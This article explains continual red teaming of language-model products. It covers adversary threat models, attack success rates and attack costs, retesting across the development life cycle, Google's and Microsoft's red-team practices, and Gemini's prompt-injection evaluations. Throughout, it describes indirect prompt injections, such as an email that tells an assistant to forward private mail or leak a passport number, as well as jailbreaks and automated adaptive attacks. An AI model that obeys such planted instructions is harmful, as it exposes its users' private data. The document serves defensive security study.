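# Continual Red Teaming in the Secure AI Development Life Cycle: Adversaries, Attack Cost and Attack Likelihood

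## Adversaries, attacks and the quantities a test can estimate

Red teaming tests a system by having people or programs act as its adversary. In artificial intelligence (AI), the system is usually a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to generate more, together with any services the developer has connected to it, such as a search engine, a mailbox or a payment service. Continual red teaming repeats this testing before and after release, as the model and product change and new attacks appear. It is one part of the secure AI development life cycle, the set of security tasks that a developer attaches to each stage of a system's life from design to retirement.

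The argument for repeated testing predates language models. In its 2012 *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote that any risk assessment is useful only for a limited time, because the system, its surroundings and the threats to it keep changing. A successful red-team attack shows that the attack can work, but not who would mount it, what it would cost them or how likely they are to succeed. A developer also needs that information to decide what to fix first.

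### Red teams, penetration tests and benchmarks

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the term "red teaming" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces represented Prussian forces and red pieces the enemy. In Cold War simulations at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, red represented the Soviet Union. In the 1980s, the US National Security Agency brought the practice to computing by having independent evaluators simulate attackers against classified systems.

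NIST's *red team* glossary entry keeps the military idea of an authorised group that emulates how a potential adversary could attack an organisation, in order to show what a successful attack would lead to and which defences hold. Penetration testing is narrower. In the wording that recurs in NIST's *penetration testing* entry, assessors working under specific constraints try to defeat a system's security features. They therefore start from the system rather than from an adversary they want to emulate.

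Penetration testing and red teaming overlap. In another definition in NIST's glossary, penetration testers mimic real attacks with real attackers' tools, which is a good part of what red teams do. Majumdar and colleagues, by contrast, want red teams to question whether a product needs AI at all, well before there is anything to attack. Attack cost and likelihood depend on the attacker as much as on the system, so the emulated adversary is the part of red teaming that matters for estimating them.

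A fixed benchmark is a list of test inputs with a scoring rule, which developers run unchanged on each model. It is cheap to run and lets developers compare versions. But no attacker adapts to the model's defences during the test, so a model that scores well may be protected against little beyond the inputs on the list.

### Two attacks on an email assistant

Suppose a company sells an assistant that summarises email. It can read its owner's inbox and it can also send messages for her.

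A jailbreak is a user input that gets a model to break its safety rules. Here the mailbox's owner is the attacker. She asks the assistant to write a fraudulent message in a colleague's name, and when it refuses, she changes the request until it complies.

In an indirect prompt injection, the owner is the victim. An outsider sends her an email containing an instruction to the assistant, such as one to forward her private messages to an outside address. When she asks for her daily summary, the assistant fetches the new mail, and the outsider's words enter the model's input alongside her request. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind report on the company's Gemini models, explains that this can work because current models do not perfectly tell instructions from data. If the model follows the planted instruction,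 it calls the function that sends mail, and the surrounding software carries out the call.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests may not prevent the injection, because forwarding an email is an ordinary task for an assistant. Shi and colleagues therefore separate safety from security. They use the example of a battery, whose safety depends on how often it fails in normal use and whose security depends on how easily someone can make it fail remotely. Jailbreaks and injections also need different scoring. Many outputs can count as a successful jailbreak, and judges may disagree about some of them, whereas the injection succeeds only if the assistant calls the right function with the private data in it. A jailbreak success rate is therefore a poor guide to how often injections succeed, even on the same model.

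### Writing down the adversary

A threat model describes who attacks, what they want, what they know and what they can reach. According to an OECD summary, NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning sorts them by the attacker's goals, capabilities and access, and knowledge of the learning process.

Shi and colleagues' threat model for Gemini is a good example. The adversary wants to extract private information, such as a passport number, from the user's conversation. They cannot change the user's request but can plant text in data that the model may retrieve. They may guess the sort of request the user makes ("summarise my emails") but do not know the private information in advance. The threat model includes two levels of access. With black-box access, the adversary sees only the model's outputs. With grey-box access, they also see, or can approximate, the probabilities that the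 model assigns to possible outputs. A third level, common in the research literature, is white-box access, in which the adversary knows the model's architecture and internal parameters.

Shi and colleagues did not subject the adversary to rate limits (caps on how many requests an account may send) or monitoring, because they wanted attacks that did not depend on the details of one product. That choice is sensible for measuring a model, but it makes their adversary freer than an outsider who faces the finished product. A threat model for estimating likelihood therefore also has to include the adversary's resources and tolerance of detection.

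NIST's 2012 guide has usable scales for an adversary's capability, intent and targeting, each with five levels from very low to very high. Capability combines expertise, resources and opportunity. Intent includes concern about detection. Adversaries on the two lowest levels of intent do not care about being noticed. Those on the middle levels care a good deal, especially when they plan to stay for a long time. Those on the highest level care only to the extent that exposure would get in the way of their goal.

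The table below gives a threat model of the email assistant for three adversaries. The profiles are illustrative and don't come from NIST, though the last two rows draw on NIST's scales.

| | Curious user | Criminal seeking money | Well-funded state group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | See whether the assistant will break its rules | Collect passwords, reset links or payments from many mailboxes | Read one official's correspondence for months |
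| Knowledge | Tips from public forums, own experience of the product | Published attacks and the requests that users commonly make; not the contents of any mailbox | The same, plus research on the target, her contacts and her employer's software |
| Access | An ordinary account | Can email anyone; can buy accounts to practise on | The same, plus perhaps a supplier or an insider, and similar models of its own for practice |
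| Resources | A free evening | Moderate, and the takings must exceed the outlay | Specialists, a large budget, many coordinated attempts |
| Tolerance of detection | High: the worst outcome is a closed account | Medium: closed accounts are a business expense, arrest is not | Low while it prepares or keeps a foothold; higher once exposure no longer threatens the goal |

The same defence affects these three adversaries very differently. Closing accounts after suspicious requests will stop most curious users and will raise the criminal's expenses, but it does nothing against a group that rehearses on its own hardware. One adversary can also help another. A curious user who posts a working jailbreak on a forum gives the criminal a skill that the criminal would otherwise have had to acquire.

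### The 2024 critique

For some years, few red teams that published their exercises stated which column of such a table they had in mind. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 104 research papers and six public exercises on systems such as GPT-4, Bing Chat and early versions of Claude. A US executive order on AI at the time defined red teaming as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities, but did not specify what resources the testers should have. The review proposed questions for future exercises, including whether the red team's resources "realistically mirror those of the adversary".

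It was often unclear which adversary a developer's red team represented. Crowdsourced testers worked for about 30 to 50 minutes per task and reached the models only through the developer's programming interface. Some of them kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce, so harder kinds may have gone untested. Subject experts had far longer, six or seven months in two cases, but the developers did not disclose what those teams cost. The research papers had no common adversary either. Some assumed an attacker who could only type prompts, others one who could corrupt the training data, and others one with enough computing power to search automatically for text that defeats the model's safeguards.

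A mismatch between testers and real adversaries can mislead in both directions. Testers with half an hour will miss what a patient criminal finds, while a researcher with white-box access will find attacks that most criminals could not construct. Feffer and colleagues relied on what companies had chosen to publish and acknowledged that more testing happened privately, so their review is better evidence of what companies disclosed in 2022 and 2023 than of how they tested. Their question about resources still applies to any attack result, including the much larger automated ones that followed.

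### Success rates, adaptation and cost

The number that red teams most often report is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test cases in which an attack reaches its stated goal. For an attack text *x* and *N* test cases,

$$\mathrm{ASR}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i(x),$$

where $s_i(x)$ is 1 if the attack succeeds in case *i* and 0 if it fails. In the Gemini tests each case is a different invented conversation with a different private item in it.

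A team that tries several attack texts can report their average success rate or the highest one. Shi and colleagues report the highest within each class of attack, measured on conversations that were not used to develop the attack. This is appropriate for an adversary who can practise first and then send the strongest version, but it would overstate the success rate of one who picks an attack at random. What counts as a low rate also depends on the adversary. At a success rate of one in a thousand, a criminal whose email reaches 100,000 assistants can expect about 100 victims, while a state group with one target and one attempt has a one in a thousand chance of success.

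A test's results also depend on whether the attack responds to the defence. A static attack is fixed in advance, whereas an adaptive attack changes in response to the defence under test. Shi and colleagues found that many defences that did well against their static set failed when the attacks were changed slightly, and they consider adaptive testing necessary for a realistic assessment of protection. NIST uses the term threat shifting for the ways in which adversaries respond to safeguards: they may wait, choose a less protected target, add resources or change their method. An adaptive test captures the change of method and, if the budget allows, the added resources. It cannot show that an attacker has moved on to another company's assistant, which would also reduce the developer's risk.

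A universal attack works across many users, conversations or requests. The injected email must do this to some extent anyway, because its sender knows neither the private data nor the earlier conversation. Shi and colleagues treat universal attacks as the most worrying case because the attacker pays for development once and can then use the result against many people for the cost of sending email.

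Attack cost consists of money, queries, time, skill and the risk of detection. A query is one input that the attacker sends to the target model while developing the attack. Queries are the easiest part to count. The automated attacks on Gemini tried each candidate text on a batch of 25 to 50 conversations, so a hundred rounds of improvement would take 2,500 to 5,000 queries. The query count partly reflects money, time and detection risk, because the attacker pays for queries, waits for them where there are rate limits, and leaves a record that the provider may notice. An attacker who practices on a model they control leaves no such record. The count does not include the expertise needed to write the attack program, and other attackers need much less expertise once the program is public.

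### What one successful attack leaves open

Suppose that the red team's email works and the test assistant forwards a private message. Four questions remain.

1. Would anyone try it?
2. Could they reach the target?
3. Would it work there?
4. What harm would follow?

Whether anyone would attempt an attack depends on the adversary's goals and on whether there are easier ways to reach them. A criminal who can get the same password with an ordinary fraudulent email has little reason to learn prompt injection. Evidence about this has to come from threat intelligence, meaning what defenders learn about real attackers from abuse, incidents and public sources, because testing the model cannot provide it.

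Test designs skip the question of reach more often than any other, by assuming that the attack gets to the model. Shi and colleagues always show the model the malicious email, as a worst case, and note that a real attack could fail because the model never retrieves the email. A spam filter might also remove it first. Reach can change even when the model does not. NIST (2025) describes poisoning, the corruption of a model's training, as difficult in the real world because the attacker needs control over the training process. But Microsoft gave the public that control in 2016 when it updated its chatbot Tay from conversations with Twitter users, who ruined it in less than 24 hours. A developer who adds a shared calendar to the email assistant similarly opens a new path for attacks, which earlier tests did not cover.

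An attack success rate is evidence about whether an attack would work, but the system tested may differ from the one released. The Gemini tests ran on the model directly, while the released products have further safeguards around it.

Harm is separate from the other quantities. NIST assesses the probability that an attack has an adverse effect, regardless of the size of that effect, then combines this likelihood with impact to obtain risk. The same attack, with the same success rate, can forward a lunch invitation or a password reset link, and the harm differs between the two.

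Attack likelihood is the probability that a given kind of attack is attempted and succeeds within a stated period. Estimating it requires answers to the first three questions, about attempt, reach and success, while an attack success rate usually covers only the third. One definition in NIST's glossary entry for *likelihood* is the probability that a threat "is capable of exploiting" a vulnerability, which leaves out whether anyone will try. Under the 2012 guide, which does include the attempt, an organisation first assesses the chance that an adversary starts the attack within a set period, such as the next year. It then assesses the chance that the attack does damage once started, and combines the two. The second step covers both reach and success.

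Combining these estimates numerically is a task for quantitative models, but the quantities being estimated affect each other. When someone publishes a cheap universal attack, more people try it and a larger share of them succeed, so a developer who then updates only the success rate will still get the likelihood wrong.

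## How developers repeat adversarial testing from design to retirement

Attack likelihood changes as the product and the attacks in circulation change, so developers have to decide what to test at each stage of a system's life and which events make earlier results outdated.

### What to test at each stage, and when to test again

Majumdar and colleagues divide the life of an AI system into seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. They want red teams to test both the model and the whole system at every stage. They describe in detail what to examine but name few events that should prompt a new test.

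Two documents from standards bodies fill much of that gap. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), a NIST publication, recommends retesting after developers retrain a model or add a data source. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, adds changed settings and major updates as triggers for retesting. The table combines the three sources and applies them to the email assistant. A few triggers, such as the one for inception, are inferences from the purpose of the tests at that stage.

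| Stage | What the red team examines | Decision that the result feeds | Change that calls for a new test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | Whether the product needs AI, who might misuse it, what it must never do | Whether to build it, and with which prohibitions | A new purpose or a new group of users |
| Design | Architecture, permissions, outside components, means of noticing and stopping an attack | Which mailbox functions the assistant gets, and which need the owner's confirmation | A new or altered setting, connection or permission |
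| Data | Where the data comes from, who can tamper with it, whether it exposes private details | Which sources to use, clean or drop | A new data source, or a revision based on user feedback |
| Development | The model under attack, the training process, software libraries, links between the model and other programs | Whether this version can go forward to release | Retraining, or a new model or library from a supplier |
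| Deployment | The finished product in its real surroundings, including updates and rollback | Whether to release, delay or limit access | Each new deployment, for example at another customer |
| Maintenance | Monitoring and incident response, and new attacks on the current version | Whether to patch, retrain, roll back or switch off | A major update, an incident, a newly published attack or a drift in behaviour |
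| Retirement | Leftover data and access, services that still depend on the assistant, its successor | What to delete, what to keep and when to move users | A transfer of the model or data to another owner |

At inception and design there is no running system to attack, so the red team reasons about possible attacks. It might ask what an attacker could achieve by hiding an instruction in an email if the model obeyed it. An assistant that can send mail without its owner's confirmation could forward her private messages. Removing that permission takes little work at this stage, and it limits the harm from every later injection, including those that nobody has found yet. After release, customers may rely on the permission, which would make it harder to remove. ETSI requires developers to grant a system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function.

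Developers need to test a model again after retraining it, because retraining can change its behaviour well beyond what they intended. The new version may comply with a request that the previous one refused. A model bought from someone else also needs a new test. Under the ETSI standard, a company must re-run evaluations on any released model it intends to use, so the maker of the email assistant could not simply cite its supplier's results.

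During maintenance, developers repeat adversarial testing by re-running old attacks and by looking for new ones. Booth and colleagues suggest that developers consider re-running old attacks automatically on each new version. This regression testing shows whether an update has reopened an old vulnerability, but finding new vulnerabilities requires new attacks.

The red team can also test the monitoring itself. Majumdar and colleagues warn that frequent false alarms can wear down the staff who should respond to real ones. If the team attacks the email assistant for a week and nobody notices, the developer has evidence that an attacker's risk of detection is low, which the attack success rate doesn't measure.

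Booth and colleagues recommend that developers set criteria in advance for when to stop using a model and when to return to an earlier version. The earlier version may lack defences that developers added later, so it makes sense to test it against current attacks before anyone needs it. Developers also need a way for outsiders to report methods of getting around a model's safeguards. According to the trade magazine Professional Security, two British government bodies, the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute, have suggested principles for programmes that do this. Majumdar and colleagues also propose shared reporting across companies, since an attack on one model may work on another.

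When developers retire the email assistant, they can use its records of past attacks as a first set of tests for its successor, because the new system will probably read the same mailboxes. But those records describe working attacks, and a careless handover could pass them to an adversary.

### Google Workspace's cycle

*Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google organises the maintenance stage for Workspace, its set of office programs, which includes Gmail and Docs. The Gemini assistant in Workspace reads material that outsiders can write, so it is a large-scale version of the email assistant.

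Attacks enter the cycle from four sources. Specialist staff attack the products using realistic user profiles. Automated systems generate attacks and improve them over repeated rounds. Outside researchers report attacks for rewards, and Google invites some of them to live events where they can try unreleased features. Staff also search social media, press releases and blogs for published attacks. The source of an attack gives some indication of the resources an attacker needs, since anyone can copy an attack from a blog, but most people could not find one that took specialists weeks to discover.

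A researcher might report that an instruction hidden in a shared document makes the assistant leak private text through a web link. Google's trust, security and safety teams first reproduce the attack and check whether they already know about it. They then record it in a central vulnerability catalogue by technique and impact, and assign someone to deal with it.

Next, the team uses a system called Simula to generate synthetic variants of the attack, because a defence trained only on the original might learn to recognise its wording and miss the same trick in other words. The team retrains the defence on some variants and tests it on others. However, the test variants still derive from attacks in the catalogue, so a good result is only weak evidence that the defence would stop a kind of attack nobody has reported.

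The team then updates four kinds of defence:

- **Fixed rules** include asking the user for confirmation, cleaning web links and limiting which tools the assistant may use one after another. Staff can change these through configuration, so they are the quickest response to an urgent attack.
- **Machine-learning defences** need retraining on the new variants.
- **Defences that use a language model** get new instructions, which staff refine against an agreed measure of effectiveness.
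- **Gemini itself** receives further training to ignore instructions planted in data while still carrying out the user's request.

Finally, the team simulates attacks on several Workspace programs with and without the new defence, using the same standard test materials both times. If nothing else differs between the two runs, any change in the results comes from the defence. The simulation also covers the whole product, so it is closer to what an outsider would face than a test of the model alone.

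Gavish writes that training Gemini in this way has reduced the success rate of attacks without making the model less efficient at routine work, but he does not give the rate before or after. A fall from 40% to 20% or from 0.4% to 0.2% would halve the rate, but the criminal with 100,000 targets could still expect 20,000 victims in the first case and only 200 in the second. Google DeepMind's published success rates do not supply the missing figures, because they are for the model alone.

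The post also omits the number of attacks in the test, the time from report to repair and the share of harmless requests that the defences block. Its only performance figure is a 75% increase in synthetic data generation, which concerns the production of test material rather than protection. The post does not state how much effort the attacks took to develop. The catalogue would be a convenient place to record this, since whoever reports an attack usually knows roughly how many hours and queries it took.

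Gavish also does not say whether the comparison includes adaptive attacks, which Google's automated attackers could supply, or only variants that the team generated beforehand.

### Microsoft's red teaming of 100 products

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of systems. Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018. Between 2021 and October 2024, the team ran more than 80 operations on over 100 products, including models and complete applications.

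The team describes each attack by the system, the actor, the methods, the weakness that made the attack possible and the impact. In one example, similar to the email assistant case, a scammer sends a message with a hidden instruction, and the assistant shows its user a malicious link. Other actors have no bad intentions. In one operation, team members played a chatbot user in distress, who could come to harm without attacking anything. Recording the actor partly addresses the complaint by Feffer and colleagues that published exercises leave the adversary unclear.

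To plan an operation, the team starts with the harm it wants to prevent and works backwards to the ways someone could cause it. It also considers what the model can do. A small model that cannot read base64, a common way of encoding data as text, will not follow instructions hidden in it, so testing for such attacks would probably waste effort. A larger successor may read base64 easily. Because an attack can fail when a model is too weak to understand it and succeed once the model improves, there is an important reason to repeat tests that a model has already passed.

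Many of the team's successful attacks were simple, in that they needed little computing power or access to the model. Hand-written attacks often worked as well as attacks calculated from the model's internal parameters, and sometimes better. Calculated attacks take a lot of computing power and usually need full access to the model, which most commercial systems do not give. In one operation, the team combined several hand-written injections to discover a system's internal functions, have the model write a program that used them, and extract private user data. None of the steps needed access to the model's parameters, but it took experts to combine them.

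In one case that involved hardly any AI, a video-processing service used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a widely used media program. An attacker could have uploaded a crafted file to reach the service's internal resources. The developers updated FFmpeg and isolated it from the network. Retesting only after the model changes would miss this kind of weakness, because an old component can become dangerous when someone publishes a flaw in it, even if the developer has changed nothing.

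The team uses PyRIT, its own open-source program, to run attacks in large numbers. Models can respond differently to the same input, so repeated runs help to estimate how often a failure occurs. In a test of an image generator for gender bias, for example, the team sent each prompt 50 times. Fifty runs are enough to find a common failure but not to rule out a rare one. If an attack fails in all of *n* independent runs, the highest success probability *p* still compatible with that result at 95% confidence satisfies

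$$(1-p)^n = 0.05.$$

For *n* = 50, *p* is about 0.058, so an attack that never worked in the test might still work as often as about once in 17 attempts. Lowering that limit to one in a thousand takes about 3,000 runs without a success. The estimate holds only for the input and system version tested.

Bullwinkel and colleagues do not believe that technical advances alone can guarantee safety. They adopt conventional cybersecurity's aim of raising the cost of a successful attack, ideally well above what the attacker would gain. One way to do this is a break-fix cycle, in which a red team attacks a system, its developers repair it and the team attacks again, until the system withstands a wide range of attacks. Microsoft used such cycles on its Phi-3 language models. The repairs need testing too, since they can introduce new risks.

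I expect this aim to work best against the criminal in the earlier threat model, who has to cover expenses. The curious user attacks for enjoyment and has no income to weigh against her costs, and a state group may value an official's correspondence more than any cost a developer can impose. Microsoft's progress is also hard to judge from the report, because Bullwinkel and colleagues say that jailbreaking most models is currently cheap but don't give an attacker's hours, queries or expected gain for any of their five case studies. If developers end the break-fix cycle once the system resists many kinds of attack, the cheapest remaining attack may still earn more than it costs.

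### What companies' own accounts can establish

Gavish and Bullwinkel et al. both describe their employers' work. Their accounts are good evidence that the procedures exist and that certain attacks worked. Microsoft has little reason to invent a flaw in a video service, and the description of the repair makes the case more credible.

They are much weaker evidence that the procedures make products safer. The companies choose which cases to publish and can leave out the embarrassing ones, and a red team's report doesn't include the attacks the team missed. The count of a hundred tested products measures activity, but a reader would also want to know how many serious flaws the team found and how many of them the developers repaired. Bullwinkel and colleagues can't confirm the number of repairs on their own, because their team finds the risks and leaves the repairs to the product teams.

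Companies have a fair reason to keep working attacks secret, but that reason does not cover everything they leave out. For example, Google could publish an attack's success rate before and after a repair, and the hours its testers needed to find the attack, without revealing how to carry it out.

### What official documents require

Standards and laws could require developers to repeat adversarial testing, but most of the official documents only recommend it.

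The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published the *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* in November 2023, together with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and 21 other agencies. According to the assurance company LRQA, the Guidelines advise developers to release a system only after security evaluations that include benchmarking and red teaming. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023) lists monitoring and update management among the Guidelines' post-deployment tasks. The Guidelines are not legally binding.

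The NIST publication by Booth and colleagues is voluntary as well. NIST published it in July 2024 to carry out a task in President Biden's executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. It lists red teaming among the tests developers can use, along with penetration testing and others. Under a high-priority task, it recommends: "Retest AI models when they are retrained or new data sources are added." Under a medium-priority task, it recommends testing models frequently, mainly by automated means, without specifying an interval. The publication covers developing models and integrating them into other software, but not deploying or operating AI systems, so it is of limited use to a company that only runs an assistant built by someone else.

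ETSI's standard requires developers to test every model and system as part of a security assessment before release, and it requires the organisations that operate a system to test it before deployment. After a major update, it only recommends that developers treat the system as a new version and test it again. For example, if the email assistant's developer adds a setting that lets the assistant read shared calendars, the standard requires an analysis of the new security risks, as it does for any new setting at any stage. It recommends new security tests only if the change counts as a major update. The standard's provisions don't mention red teaming by name, but they recommend that developers use independent security testers.

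According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, ETSI's AI security standard builds on the NCSC Guidelines. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. Adoption does not make it law. The Estonian edition, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), has been valid since 31 December 2025, and its catalogue entry lists no related directive or regulation. Customers can still require a supplier by contract to meet the standard.

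Article 55 of the EU AI Act legally requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, which includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing. These are roughly the most capable models, whose failures could affect public safety or society on a large scale. The requirement has applied since August 2025, but the article sets no required frequency for testing.

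The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives more detail. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) describes the Code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the Act. Developers who sign it write a framework for managing systemic risk. According to the law firm Kennedys, they then conduct lighter evaluations at trigger points during the model's life. They also assess the framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think it is no longer adequate. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* from artificialintelligenceact.eu adds that they should update the framework in response to new risks, incidents or significant changes. The yearly deadline applies to the framework, so it does not by itself require a new red-team exercise every year. These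 details may change, since the European Commission says its AI Office will review the Code at least every two years.

Article 55 will usually not apply to a company that builds an email assistant on someone else's model. It may apply to the model's provider, but the provider's tests for large-scale harm may not reveal that a particular assistant forwards private mail.

These documents also do little to help developers estimate attack cost. Neither Booth and colleagues nor ETSI asks testers to record the time, queries or skill that a successful attack took, so a developer could follow both documents fully and still have only a list of attacks that worked. ETSI does tell operators to consider cost when they choose defences, but it means the cost of implementing the defence.

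### The argument that no guardrail is fully robust

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) argues that no guardrail can stop every harmful request. His argument adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that a finite set of mathematical rules cannot prove every true mathematical statement. If he is right, developers have a reason to keep attacking their own guardrails.

Let Π be a policy on what users may ask, and let Γ be the set of prompts that the policy treats as unacceptable. A checker *C* takes a statement *T* and a proposed proof *p*, and returns 1 only if *p* is a valid proof of *T*. Vassilev's main theorem is that for any checker there is a true statement *T* about the unacceptable prompts such that

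$$C(T,p) \neq 1 \quad \text{for every } p.$$

The proof follows a version of Gödel's theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. With the reasoning filled in, it goes as follows.

1. Γ is infinite. If it had a longest prompt, an attacker could add some harmless words to that prompt and get a longer one.
2. Choose a number *n* and consider the statement "every program that outputs the prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits". There are only finitely many programs of *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true for infinitely many prompts in Γ.
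3. Suppose that the checker could verify this statement for some prompt. Then one could write a program that goes through all the prompts in Γ and all possible proofs, stops at the first verified case and outputs that prompt. The program consists of a fixed part and the number *n*, which takes only about log₂ *n* bits to write down. For *n* = 1,000,000, that is 20 bits.
4. For a large enough *n*, this program is shorter than *n* bits. But it outputs a prompt that supposedly only longer programs can output, which is a contradiction. The checker can therefore never verify the statement, even though it is true for infinitely many prompts.

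Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. I don't think this follows. The statement the checker cannot prove is about the length of programs, which a filter does not need to know to block a prompt. A filter that rejects every message would be useless, but it would stop every unacceptable prompt, and the theorem would still hold. Step 3 also assumes that a program can list the prompts in Γ, but such a program would already separate unacceptable prompts from acceptable ones, as a perfect filter must.

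Vassilev offers a second theorem for real models, which accept prompts of limited length. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so a complete list of the unacceptable ones could exist in principle, but he says there are not enough resources on Earth to test every prompt that fits into a modern model's input. The proof of this theorem also has a gap. In one of its two cases, the statement about program length is false for every unacceptable prompt, but the proof must produce a true statement that the checker cannot prove.

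Vassilev's informal argument about ambiguity is more convincing. A request to explain how people break the encryption that banks use could come from a historian, a student of cryptography or a thief. If all three type the same words, a filter that checks only the words has to treat them alike, either turning away the student or helping the thief. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a different theoretical result, that for any output a model has some chance of producing, there is a long enough prompt that will elicit it. The prompt may need to be longer than a real product accepts, but unlike the theorem about program length, this result directly addresses the model's behaviour.

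These arguments give developers good reason to doubt that testing will ever be finished. Vassilev recommends that developers keep searching for new adversarial prompts and update the policy after each discovery, because a prompt that beat the old policy may fail against the new one. But an argument that a successful attack exists does not establish how often attacks succeed or how hard they are to find. Trying every combination will open both a four-digit lock and a twelve-digit lock, but it takes at most 10,000 attempts for the first and up to a trillion for the second.

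The infinite number of unacceptable prompts does not indicate how great the danger is either. Step 1 produces them by adding harmless words to a prompt already in the set, so they could all be versions of one attack, and one repair might stop them all. Only experiments that count the attacker's queries can show whether a round of testing and repair raises the number needed for the next successful attack from ten to ten thousand, or hardly changes it.

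## Controlled experiments on attack success and cost: the Gemini evaluations

In a 2025 study, Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran automated attacks on successive versions of Gemini and counted the queries used. Between Gemini 2.0 and Gemini 2.5, the company trained the model to ignore injected instructions, so the results can be compared before and after that training. Gemini 2.5 resisted most of the team's existing attacks, but one attack developed against it still succeeded in 94.6% of test cases.

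### How the test works

Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes a version of the test in which the user ends each invented conversation by asking for a summary of her latest email. The attacker has written that email to extract a private detail, such as her passport number. In another scenario, the attacker's text arrives through the calendar.

Because the conversations are synthetic, the test puts nobody's data at risk, and the testers know which number to look for. But synthetic conversations may be tidier than real ones. A real mailbox is full of old newsletters and half-finished threads, which might distract the model from the attack or make the attack harder to recognise.

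The team measures each attack on 500 conversations that it did not use for practice. A sample of this size keeps the sampling error small. A rate of 94.6%, or 473 successes, has a 95% confidence interval of about 92% to 96%. The interval accounts only for the choice of conversations, and another run of the same attack program might produce a much better or worse email.

An attack counts as successful only if it produces the correct function call with the private item in it, such as an outgoing email containing a particular passport number. A program that checks for this is much harder to fool than the automatic scoring in one of the tests in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). In that test, the attacking program earned high scores by repeating a phrase many times, which made the target model likely to echo it but did not measure how well the defence worked.

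This success rule also covers only one kind of theft. An injected email that makes the assistant give its user a false summary counts as a failed attack, even though the attacker has manipulated the model. The success rate may therefore understate how often outsiders can influence the assistant.

### What the attacker learns from each query

Google describes three automated attacks, which differ in the feedback they need. Actor Critic and Beam Search use the probability that the target model would carry out the attack, which requires grey-box access under the study's threat model. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) uses only the text that the model produces, so it needs only black-box access.

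An attacker who can see probabilities can track progress before the first success. If one draft has a 1% chance of working and the next has a 3% chance, both will probably fail, but the attacker knows that the second is better. An attacker who sees only text gets two refusals and has to judge which was less firm. An outsider who uses the finished email assistant normally sees only text, so the TAP results are more relevant for most criminals.

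An attack that uses more feedback is not always more dangerous. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes the same email test and compares Gemini 2.0 with the older Gemini 1.5. The newer models resisted some classes of attack better, but TAP's success rate on Gemini 2.0 Flash was 16.2% higher than its already very high rate on Gemini 1.5 Flash. TAP relies on natural language, including role-play. A model that has become better at following a story may also be easier to mislead with one. If Google had repeated only the attacks that the newer models resisted better, it would have concluded that the update made Gemini safer against all attacks.

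### An attack for less than $10

Shi and colleagues report that a highly successful attack on Gemini 2.0 Flash, without added defences, cost less than $10 to develop. Every adversary in the earlier threat model could afford that, including the curious user.

The price is even less of an obstacle for the criminal, because the attack is universal and its $10 cost can be spread over 100,000 emails, which comes to a hundredth of a cent per target. A defence that made the attack a hundred times as expensive to develop would raise the cost to $1,000, or one cent per target. That would still be trivial if even a few of the stolen messages contained a password reset link. The state group has one target and cannot spread its costs, but $1,000 is a tiny part of its budget.

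Money was probably never the main barrier. The $10 excludes the cost of the specialists who built the attack program, so it is a better estimate of the cost of another attack for someone who already has such a program than of a beginner's first attack.

### What changed between Gemini 2.0 and Gemini 2.5

Google DeepMind first tried defences that leave the model unchanged. Its *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) lists six. Three change the prompt, for example by paraphrasing the retrieved data or by marking it off from the user's request (spotlighting). The other three check data on its way in or out, for example by asking the model to review its own answer. Spotlighting and self-review were among the defences that became much less effective once the attacks adapted to them.

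The company then trained Gemini on a large set of realistic scenarios containing injections from its automated attackers. The training taught the model to answer the user's original request and ignore the injected instructions. Shi and colleagues report a 47% reduction in attack success for Gemini 2.5. This figure is the average of six drops in success rate, 47.2 percentage points, and not a 47% fall in the number of successful attacks.

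A fall in the attack success rate from 98% to 51% and a fall from 50% to 3% are both 47 percentage points, but the first leaves a criminal with 17 times as many victims as the second.

An average over several attacks is also a poor summary of the risk from an adversary who can choose among them. Imagine three attacks that each work 90% of the time. After training, two of them work 10% of the time and the third still works 90% of the time. The average has fallen by 53 points, but an attacker who tries all three and keeps the best one has lost nothing except the cost of the search. For this attacker the relevant quantity is

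$$\max_{a} \mathrm{ASR}(a),$$

where *a* ranges over the attacks that they can afford to develop.

The results for Gemini 2.5 follow this pattern.

| Test on Gemini 2.5 | Success rate | Did the attacker adapt to this defence? |
|---|---|---|
| Older attacks, 1,799 prompts involving five tools | 18%, down from 92% | No |
| One attack in the calendar scenario, 500 conversations | 94.6% | Yes |
| The calendar scenario with a warning added to the prompt | 6.2% | Not stated |

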